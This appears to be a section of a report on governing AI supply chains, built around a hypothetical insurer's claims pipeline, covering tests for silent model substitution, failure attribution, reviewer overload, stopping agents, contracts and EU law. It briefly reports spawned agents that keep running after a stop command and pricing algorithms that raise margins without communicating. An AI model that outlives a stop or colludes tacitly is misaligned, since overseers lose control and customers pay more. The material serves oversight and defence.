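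### Testing a hosted model for silent changes

A supplier can replace or alter a hosted model without changing its name or address. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) warns that a supplier could also answer only some requests with a cheaper model, or switch to the advertised model whenever it recognises a test.

The simplest defence is to repeat the same test and compare the results. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, found a way to do this for language models that uses very few tokens. At the lowest randomness setting, a model nearly always starts its answer with the most likely word or word fragment. For a few inputs, two fragments are almost exactly tied for most likely, so the start of the answer varies between requests. A tiny change to the model usually breaks the tie, and the variation disappears.

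The B3IT method finds five such inputs and later sends each one three times. If two fragments are equally likely, an unchanged model will give three identical answers to one input with probability 2 × (½)³ = ¼, and will do so on all five inputs with probability (¼)⁵, or about 1 in 1,000. A changed model that no longer has any ties will give three identical answers to every input. Using several inputs therefore distinguishes a changed model from an unchanged one much better than using one.

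On small models that the researchers had deliberately altered, B3IT scored 0.90 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation of changed and unchanged models. The best competing method that used only text scored 0.61 at a similar cost. The researchers then checked 53 commercial endpoints (addresses where a provider offers a model) once a day for 23 days. Eight showed a lasting change. One provider confirmed in its public notes that it had redirected requests for a Mistral model to an entirely different model. Checking every hour would cost an average of $0.52 per endpoint per year.

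The endpoints were inexpensive, so the rate of eight in 53 may not be typical of the largest suppliers. In a later search, the method failed to find suitable inputs for more than a fifth of the 131 endpoints. The method also shows only that something changed, which could be an improvement or a repair to the supplier's machines.

A different test asks whether an endpoint really serves the model it advertises. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, run their own copy of the advertised model and measure how surprising each of the endpoint's answers would be if that copy had written it. For each answer, they calculate

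z = (actual surprise − expected surprise) ÷ standard deviation

Honest providers use different settings, which tend to shift all the answers together, so the method first corrects for a shift across the whole batch. It then counts the answers with z above 3 and raises an alarm if there are too many.

The table shows how often the method detected an endpoint that answered 10% of requests with another model. Each test used 200 requests.

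| Advertised model | Substitute | Short answers | Longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Its previous release, from an outside provider | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Its previous release, from the developer's platform | 42% | 0% |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | A smaller, related model | 89% | 100% |

The method easily detected unrelated models but could completely miss a close relative. The researchers created the mixtures by combining real answers from the substitutes with answers from their own copy. They measured false alarms on real answers from 26 honest endpoints, and the highest rate for any endpoint was 6.9%. An insurer that tested that endpoint every week would get three or four false alarms a year. Another endpoint, which openly adds its own instructions to each request, set off the alarm in 79% to 99% of tests on the advertised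 model. Whether those alarms count as false depends on what the customer thinks it is buying.

Detection rates also depend heavily on which supplier settings count as honest. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) had reported better detection than earlier methods. When Mei and colleagues adjusted that test to tolerate the full range of honest settings, it detected none of the 10% substitutions in their main comparison. They were comparing a rival's method with their own, but any customer who doesn't know a supplier's settings has to allow for the same variation.

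The insurer can use neither method on its damage-assessment model, which returns severity scores for photographs and whose parameters the supplier keeps secret. Instead, it can send the model the same 50 old photographs every week and check whether the scores change. If an update changes the scores for 5% of all photographs, the probability that at least one of the 50 scores changes is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92%. The insurer should first send the set several times in one day to learn how much the scores vary without an update. It should also mix the photographs with real claims so that the supplier cannot easily recognise them. *You've Changed* (2025), which compares samples of a language model's text from different dates, suggests that customers could share such tests through a common observatory. Insurers with the same supplier could do this if they used photographs that nobody needs to keep private.

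### Finding the component that caused a failure

Even with a complete trace, it can be hard to tell which step caused a failure. Researchers often test automated methods for finding that step on a benchmark called Who&When. According to *FALAT* (2026), it contains 184 failed runs from 127 systems of AI agents. Human annotators marked the agent responsible for each failure and the decisive step.

*DeFA* (2026) reports three sets of results for a basic method in which a language model goes through the transcript one step at a time. The method named the right agent in 41% to 47% of cases and the exact step in 22% to 27%. It came within three steps about 60% of the time. Newer methods do better, but *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that every method it compared was markedly worse at finding the step than the agent. The gap is partly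 a matter of definition because, as *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) notes, one agent may act many times in a run, so a method can choose the wrong step and still name the right agent.

These methods can suggest where a person should look first, but an insurer should not use them to decide which supplier has to pay. The benchmark also provides the full transcript of each run, while the insurer has only requests and replies for two of its five main components.

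The insurer can often learn more by repeating the run with one part replaced. Suppose it paid $1,900 for a $900 repair. It asks an assessor to list the damaged parts from the photographs and sends that list to the price tool. If the tool now returns $900, the damage-assessment model probably caused the error. If it still returns $1,900, the price tool or something it relies on probably did. This works only if the insurer kept the photographs and the tool has not changed since the original run.

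Some failures have no single cause. In Kurady and colleagues' example of authority creep, an application needs at least three problems to be escalated. The application starts with four, so whichever component removes the second one brings the number below three. If the insurer blamed that component, the blame would depend only on the order of the steps. Reid and colleagues recommend deciding in advance who is accountable for each part of a system, so that responsibility does not depend on identifying one decisive step afterwards.

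### False alarms and the limits of reviewers

Serious errors are usually rare, so even an accurate monitor can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose 10 of the insurer's 10,000 monthly payments are wrong. A monitor catches nine of them and also flags 2% of the correct payments. Staff receive about 209 alerts, of which nine, or 4%, are real. Reviewing them at five minutes each takes more than 17 hours. A reviewer who approved every flagged payment without looking would be right 96% of the time.

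Reid and colleagues describe how review deteriorates under these conditions. Reviewers come to trust the automated result and stop forming their own view, repeated requests wear down their attention, and over the years they may lose the skill to do the work themselves. The records may not reveal this. Solozobov notes that a log can show someone approved a decision, but not whether they examined it or merely clicked a button.

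Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources funded the report by Reid and colleagues, but the conclusions are the authors' own and do not commit the government to act. The report treats human review as a control to be tested like any other. An organisation can mix cases with known errors into the real ones and measure how many the reviewers catch. If the insurer plants 40 wrong prices in a month and staff stop 26, they catch about 65% of errors of that kind. For past cases without a known answer, the organisation can have someone review a sample with plenty of time, then compare the results with what staff decided under normal pressure.

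The report also recommends setting a maximum workload for each reviewer. If alerts exceed it, the organisation should slow the system down, pause less important agents or add staff. It should let automated rules handle minor, reversible actions, and reserve some ordinary decisions for people so they keep their skills. The report has no figures on how well these measures work, so the insurer would have to collect its own.

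A monitor should also show reviewers the relevant part of the trace. A reviewer who sees only "Approve payment of $1,900?" may approve it without much thought. Adding "The driver's estimate is $950, and the price rose after the last check" gives the reviewer a reason to stop.

### Pausing, revoking, switching and reversing

A reviewer who finds a problem needs the authority and the technical means to act on it. The insurer has four main options, but none fully addresses the problem.

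| Intervention | What it achieves | What it leaves undone |
|---|---|---|
| Pause automatic payments | No more wrong payments leave the insurer | Claims accumulate, and earlier payments are gone |
| Revoke the assistant's access to claim files | It cannot open any more files | Its provider keeps the copies it has |
| Switch to another price tool | The insurer no longer relies on the faulty tool | A shared catalogue or parts list may cause the same error |
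| Reverse a payment | The insurer may recover its money | The driver may have spent it |

Pausing is usually the best first step because it takes seconds and the insurer can undo it. Revoking access needs more care when an agent has started other agents. Reid and colleagues warn that these other agents can keep running after someone stops the one that started them. They recommend passing the stop command down to every agent in the chain and giving each a time limit in case the command doesn't reach it. An agent should also check its permissions immediately before each important action, which the procurement agent with the outdated spending limit did not do.

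To switch suppliers quickly, the insurer must already have a contract with the second supplier, a working connection and recent results from the same set of test cases. Without those results, it may replace a faulty tool with one whose faults it doesn't know.

Reversal is the least certain option, particularly once an action has reached another organisation. The insurer can correct an entry in its own database, but it cannot take money out of a driver's bank account. If it has authorised a repair, the garage may already have ordered parts and promised work to subcontractors, and cancelling the authorisation does not cancel those commitments. Data is even harder to recover, because the recipient can return a file and keep a copy. Reid and colleagues add that agents can complete transactions much faster than people can resolve disputes or court cases.

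They therefore recommend a clearance period, during which a transaction is agreed but not yet final. Suppose the insurer approves 300 automatic payments a day and holds each for 24 hours. If it discovers a faulty update after six hours, it can cancel every affected payment. If it takes three days, about 600 payments have already gone out and it can cancel only the last 300. The delay makes every honest driver wait an extra day, so the insurer might hold only payments above a certain amount, or those with an "unknown" verdict.

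The rules for deals between agents can also require both sides to confirm the terms in a fixed format before either is bound. The insurer's agent and the garage's agent would each state the parts, the price and the date, and a mismatch would stop the deal. Similarly, the insurer can order its own work so that the steps it cannot reverse come last. If it compares the prices before it authorises the repair, its staff can deal with a wrong price in a few minutes and avoid an argument with the garage.

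## Dividing responsibility through contracts, law and shared rules

The insurer can hold a payment or switch to another price tool on its own. But it needs the tool owner's cooperation to find out which catalogue a price came from, or to keep last month's version of the tool running. Organisations secure that cooperation through contracts, laws that oblige suppliers to help, and rules that several organisations agree to share. These arrangements also affect who pays when a component fails.

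### Contract terms for each power

A contract can give a customer part of each power it lacks. The table shows terms the insurer could ask the price tool's owner to accept. The time limits are invented.

| Power | Term | What the tool's owner would promise |
|---|---|---|
| Observe | Access to records | To log the version and catalogue behind every price, and share the log on request |
| Observe | Audit | To let an auditor test the tool and inspect the logs once a year |
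| Observe | Incident reporting | To report faulty prices within 24 hours of discovering them |
| Constrain | Limits on subcontractors | To add no new catalogue or model supplier without the insurer's consent |
| Change | Notice of changes | To give 30 days' notice and early access for testing |
| Change | Fixed versions | To keep the old version available for six months |
| Stop | Exit | To delete the insurer's data and keep the service running during a move to another supplier |

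Contractual promises are weaker than technical controls. A gateway can block a call, but if the tool's owner breaks a promise to keep a version fixed, the insurer usually has only a legal claim afterwards. The insurer should therefore still test the tool regularly for unannounced changes.

In *Governing Supply Chains for AI Systems*, published on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, the technology executive Kostakis Bouzoukas recommends that company boards make such terms a condition of launching a product. Bouzoukas would treat dependence on a supplier as "not yet controlled" unless the company can get notice of the supplier's changes, test them before they reach users and roll them back. Companies have reviewed their suppliers for decades, usually on the assumption that the buyer decides when a new version goes live and can reproduce a failure on its own machines. With a hosted model, the buyer may not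 be able to do either.

Bouzoukas also proposes testing whether managers can show, within one business day of a significant change or incident, what changed, whom it affected and which controls worked. The insurer could identify the affected drivers from its own payment records, but it would need the owner's log to learn what had changed.

### Why suppliers refuse, and what a small buyer can do

Suppliers are reluctant to make promises about components they don't control. The law firm Loeb & Loeb explains in *60 Seconds on Tech & Sourcing* that customers are used to one main contractor being responsible for everything it delivers. But AI vendors often build on a foundation model, a general-purpose model that another company owns. A vendor may accept responsibility for its own tool but decline to take responsibility for the model's errors or guarantee that the model complies with the law.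 The customer's audit rights often don't extend beyond the vendor.

Suppliers also have secrets to protect. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026) lists source code, model weights and performance figures, which could help competitors, and details of security weaknesses, which could help attackers. Answering questions costs money, especially for a supplier with many customers. So does keeping a fixed version available, because the supplier must keep running and securing old software, perhaps for a single customer.

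Small buyers can rarely overcome these objections by insisting. Melina Beykou observes in *How AI is Quietly Becoming a Supply Chain Problem*, a commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI, that users may lack the bargaining power and technical visibility to examine upstream suppliers, and that each supplier can reasonably describe itself as one link in a longer chain.

A small buyer can still ask for weaker commitments. Loeb & Loeb suggest that a vendor that cannot offer an audit of the model's owner could promise a good-faith effort to enforce its own audit rights, or pass on the reports the owner already provides. They also advise customers to prohibit anyone in the chain from training public models on their data. Schnurr suggests that the way a supplier shares information should depend on how sensitive it is. A supplier can publish general facts, share performance figures under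 a confidentiality agreement, and show its most sensitive records only to a trusted third party. For example, an auditor could confirm that the price tool's owner logs its catalogues without showing the logs to the insurer.

If the owner refuses even that, the insurer can rely on the tool less. For example, it could lower the limit for automatic payments from $2,000 to $1,000. If this sent 50 more claims a week to staff, at 15 minutes each, the extra work would take about 12.5 hours a week. The insurer could compare the cost of that work with the price of a supplier that offers better terms.

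### Article 25 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act assigns some of these duties by law. It distinguishes mainly between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and offers or uses it under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system in its work. Providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those that assess job applicants, have the most duties.

Under the amended text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, a company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its name on one, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another AI system so that the system becomes high-risk. The original provider then loses that role but must help the new provider. Since the 2026 amendments, this help expressly includes technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. The original provider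 does not have to help if it clearly specified that its system was not to become high-risk.

Article 25(4) of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to make a written agreement with each company that supplies a model, tool, service or other component for it. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act. The EU's AI Office may publish voluntary template terms for these agreements.

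Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt from this duty unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. The AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 89* encourages developers of exempt components to publish standard documentation anyway. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) quotes European Commission guidelines under which a model's licence must let users access, use, modify and redistribute it. Being free to download or use is not enough to make a component open-source. A company that builds an exempt component into a high-risk system must still meet its own obligations, and may have nobody to ask for help.

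Long supply chains cause a different problem. Article 25(4) refers to an agreement between the provider and each supplier, but Schnurr points out that a provider cannot make an agreement with a company it cannot identify. An agent may also select and call a web service during a task, and the service's owner may never know that a high-risk system is using it. Schnurr proposes that each company collect information from its direct suppliers and pass it down the chain. The duty would apply only to suppliers that have a direct contract with the provider concerning the high-risk system.

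This proposal is practical, but under it a company like the parts catalogue would owe no direct duty to the provider at the end of the chain. The provider would have to rely on agreements among the companies in between, which Schnurr acknowledges the Act barely addresses. The think tank that published the paper received support or input for the series from members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft. Those members bear no responsibility for the paper's conclusions, but large technology suppliers would benefit from a narrow reading of the duty.

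Nobody has to comply with the high-risk rules yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, attributes the heavy burden of compliance partly to late technical standards and late national arrangements for enforcement. The current dates, as listed in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) after an update in October 2026, are:

- **2 August 2026:** most of the Act applies.
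- **2 December 2027:** the rules apply to high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment.
- **2 August 2028:** the rules apply to high-risk AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

By October 2026, the European standards bodies had published only one of the planned standards for high-risk systems, on quality management.

Even after December 2027, the claims pipeline will probably fall outside Article 25(4). For insurance, Annex III lists risk assessment and pricing for people's life and health cover, but not the settlement of car claims. But if the insurer began using injury details from car claims to price health insurance, that new system could be high-risk, and the insurer could become its provider.

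### A wrong payment under other European laws

Suppose the insurer does business in the EU, and the price tool returns $900 for a $1,900 repair, so the driver receives $1,000 too little. The driver's contract is with the insurer, so the insurer has to pay the rest of what the policy covers, whichever component failed. The insurer can then try to recover its costs from the tool's owner, but it needs evidence that the tool caused the error, and their contract may limit the owner's liability to a small sum.

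The revised Product Liability Directive would not help either of them. It makes software a product, so people can claim compensation for certain harm from defective software without proving that anyone was careless. It also lets them claim against the maker of a defective component. But it covers only death, injury, property damage and data loss, and an underpayment is a purely financial loss. Only individuals can claim compensation for their own harm, so the insurer could not use the directive to recover its extra costs.

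Under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, a supplier cannot use a contract to avoid liability for physical injuries caused by its defective software. Suppose a damage-assessment model misses a cracked steering joint, the garage leaves it unrepaired, and the driver crashes and is injured. The driver could claim against the model's supplier if the software was defective and the defect caused the injury. A court could order the supplier to disclose evidence, and could presume a defect if technical complexity made proof excessively difficult and the driver showed that a defect was likely. The directive applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026.

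The Cyber Resilience Act requires a company that sells software or connected devices in the EU to exercise due diligence over third-party components, including free and open-source ones, so that they do not compromise the product's security. If the company finds a vulnerability in a component, it must tell the component's maintainer and fix the problem in its own product. Manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents since September 2026, but most of the other duties start on 11 December 2027. The insurer does not sell its pipeline, and an unintentional pricing error is not a security flaw, so the Act would not apply to the wrong payment. It could apply to an app that the insurer gave drivers for reporting collisions.

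The most useful law for the insurer is the Digital Operational Resilience Act, or DORA. It has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025, with exceptions for some of the smallest. Under DORA, a financial firm remains fully responsible for meeting its legal obligations when it uses an outside technology supplier. It must keep a register of its technology contracts, and those contracts must cover the location and return of data, help during incidents, and termination.

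If a service supports a critical or important function, the contract must also include notice of developments that could materially affect the service, rights of access and audit, and an exit plan with a transition period. Claims payment could well be such a function. DORA requires several of the terms in the earlier table, though it does not require fixed versions. This strengthens a small insurer's bargaining position, because a supplier that refuses the terms cannot serve important functions at any firm that DORA covers.

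| Source of duty | Status on 5 December 2026 | Effect on the $1,000 underpayment |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance policy | In force | The insurer owes the driver the rest |
| Contract with the tool's owner | In force | The insurer may recover some of its costs |
| AI Act, Article 25(4) | High-risk rules start in December 2027 | Probably none, because car claims are not a listed use |
| Product Liability Directive | Covers products marketed after 9 December 2026 | None, because the loss is purely financial |
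| Cyber Resilience Act | Reporting duties in force; most others start in December 2027 | None, unless a security flaw in a covered product caused the error |
| DORA | In force | Helps the insurer obtain records, but does not decide who pays |

### Official guidance on agents

Governments also published guidance on AI agents in 2026, none of it binding. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority released its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January. The framework advises organisations to limit an agent's powers before deployment, make people meaningfully accountable, apply technical controls throughout the agent's life, and help users act responsibly. The Australian Signals Directorate, an intelligence and cybersecurity agency, produced *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* with partners from the other Five Eyes countries (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada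 and New Zealand).

Reid and colleagues recommend both documents for governing single agents. Their own report covers interactions between agents and identifies who can apply each control. They also draw on Singapore's framework for two controls that organisations have to operate jointly: tagging data with its origin as it passes between agents, and mapping the data that crosses company boundaries.

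| Guidance | Main subject | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore's framework | Deploying agents responsibly | Mainly the organisation that deploys the agent |
| *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* | Adopting agents safely | Mainly the organisation that adopts the agent |
| Reid and colleagues | Interactions between agents, including those of different organisations | The organisation, a group with shared rules, or operators of public infrastructure |

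None of the three is legally binding on an insurer, although a court or regulator might treat them as evidence of what a careful company would do. Companies can make a recommendation binding on themselves by putting it in a contract.

### Shared rules between organisations

Contracts between pairs of companies become unwieldy when many companies' agents deal with each other. Under federated governance, the companies can all sign one agreement instead. Reid and colleagues compare this to a flight from Sydney to Singapore, which is routine even though it involves two national regulators, because international aviation rules apply to both. They also cite a 2025 trial in which the payments network Swift helped 13 banks improve fraud detection by sharing patterns instead of customers' data.

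A group of insurers and garages could start by agreeing on what words mean. An insurer's agent might send "approved" to mean that the repair estimate is reasonable, while a garage's agent takes it as permission to order parts. A common message format would not reveal the misunderstanding, since both agents would put the word in the correct field. Reid and colleagues therefore recommend a shared vocabulary, a named process for disputes, and an incident plan that everyone accepts in advance. Members would also test their agents together in a shared environment.

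Some controls work only if the group makes them compulsory. Reid and colleagues describe research on German petrol stations, which found that profit margins rose by about 36% where two or three competitors had all adopted pricing algorithms, even though the algorithms had no explicit way to communicate. A company that profits from this effect has little reason to look for it, so the marketplace has to monitor prices across all its members.

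In open environments, nobody can impose such rules. An organisation can restrict its agent to a few harmless tasks and treat every other agent as untrusted, or it can join voluntary schemes for identity and reputation, which are immature. Researchers could trace the more than 1.5 million agents on the social network Moltbook to only about 17,000 human owners, so a reputation system based on agents' votes could count the same person many times. Reid and colleagues point to Let's Encrypt, a free service that made website certificates nearly universal, as a model for agent identity, but no organisation has the authority and money to run an equivalent.

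### Information lost between suppliers

Even cooperative suppliers may be unable to pass on everything a customer needs. In *AI Supply Chains*, Hopkins, Cen and colleagues (2025) represent a supply chain as a graph, with an arrow from each component to any component that depends on it. They examine a hiring tool whose developer has to explain every recommendation. Other companies' models read the applications and assess the candidates. The developer cannot probe these models as it could its own, so it has to build its explanation from those its suppliers provide. Using mathematics and experiments, Hopkins and colleagues found that the final explanations became less accurate as the chain grew longer and wider.

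This suggests that the insurer should ask for original records as well as explanations. If the tool's owner supplies the catalogue entry behind a price, the insurer can check it directly. If the owner only summarizes the catalogue company's explanation, the summary can add errors to any already in the explanation.

Hopkins and colleagues also define a hidden interaction. If a company knows its supply chain only up to *m* links upstream, it cannot see how components beyond that distance affect each other. With *m* = 1, the insurer knows only its direct suppliers. It would not notice if the damage-assessment supplier and the price tool both relied on data from the same catalogue company, and might wrongly treat their agreement as independent confirmation.

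Their concept of dispersed control helps explain why notice alone may not be enough. Control is dispersed when a supplier can make a change that no downstream adjustment can reverse. If the damage-assessment model stopped distinguishing cracked bumpers from scratched ones, the insurer could not restore the distinction by rewriting its decision rule. It would need the old version, another supplier or a member of staff.

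Separate audits can also miss problems that arise when components interact. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) illustrates this with an invented workplace chatbot. An employee writes, "I'm feeling overwhelmed". A database adds recent messages about deadlines and late nights, and an outside service classifies the case as a mental health crisis. A language model then writes a reply suited to a crisis, and the company files a formal report. An auditor who tested each component alone might find nothing wrong, and one who tested only the finished chatbot would see the overreaction but not its cause.

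Neumann and Singh support their argument with an example but do not measure how often audits miss such effects. Their reasoning is consistent with Spera's proof that safe components can form an unsafe system, so an insurer should not treat a certificate from each supplier as proof that the whole pipeline is safe. An audit clause would be more useful if it required both suppliers to help trace a sample of claims from the photographs to the payment.

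### Who should carry the duty

The case for making the deployer responsible is that it chose the components and knows what they are for. The insurer decided that a price from an outside tool could trigger a payment, and it can add a check or stop the price from triggering payments at any time. The driver also needs one company to complain to, and cannot be expected to find out whether a catalogue or a damage score caused the error. DORA follows this approach. But a deployer cannot correct a fault it cannot detect, and making it pay does not give it access to the supplier's records.

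Supporters of supplier responsibility can reply that the supplier can often prevent an error most cheaply. Suppose 200 insurers use the price tool and each spends $20,000 a year testing it, for a total of $4 million. If the owner could do better tests for $300,000, the insurers would be wasting most of their money. The owner currently has little reason to pay for those tests because the insurers bear the losses, but liability would give it one.

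A supplier may not know how customers use its tool. The same wrong price might do no harm in a rough estimate but cost a driver $1,000 if it sets an automatic payment. Schnurr warns that if suppliers' duties to share information are uncertain or excessive, suppliers may keep their components out of high-risk fields such as medicine, where AI could do a lot of good.

A shared body could verify secret information for many customers at once and recognise that errors at ten insurers came from the same catalogue, which neither side can do alone. Schnurr proposes an industry database of incidents, similar to those in aviation and cybersecurity. Reid and colleagues observe that existing public databases mostly record dramatic failures, while companies do not disclose the subtle ones they discover internally.

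Such a body would need authority as well as information. Schnurr notes that Article 25(4) provides no separate legal basis for suppliers to send information to a regulator instead of the provider. Reid and colleagues find it unclear what legal protection an operator in an open environment would have if it halted a service that many companies shared. Beykou adds that regulators struggle to enforce requirements across borders.

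The three proposals conflict less if the duty to compensate is separated from the duty to inform. The insurer can compensate the driver immediately, the tool's owner can be required to disclose changes and share records, and a shared body can check what the owner will not show its customers. The insurer could then recover the cost from the owner if the records showed that the tool was at fault.

This division does not cover losses that no single component caused. For example, two suppliers may both keep their promises, but the small effects of their tools may together keep a claim below the threshold for staff review. The insurer is the best candidate to bear such a loss because it chose to combine the tools and set the threshold.
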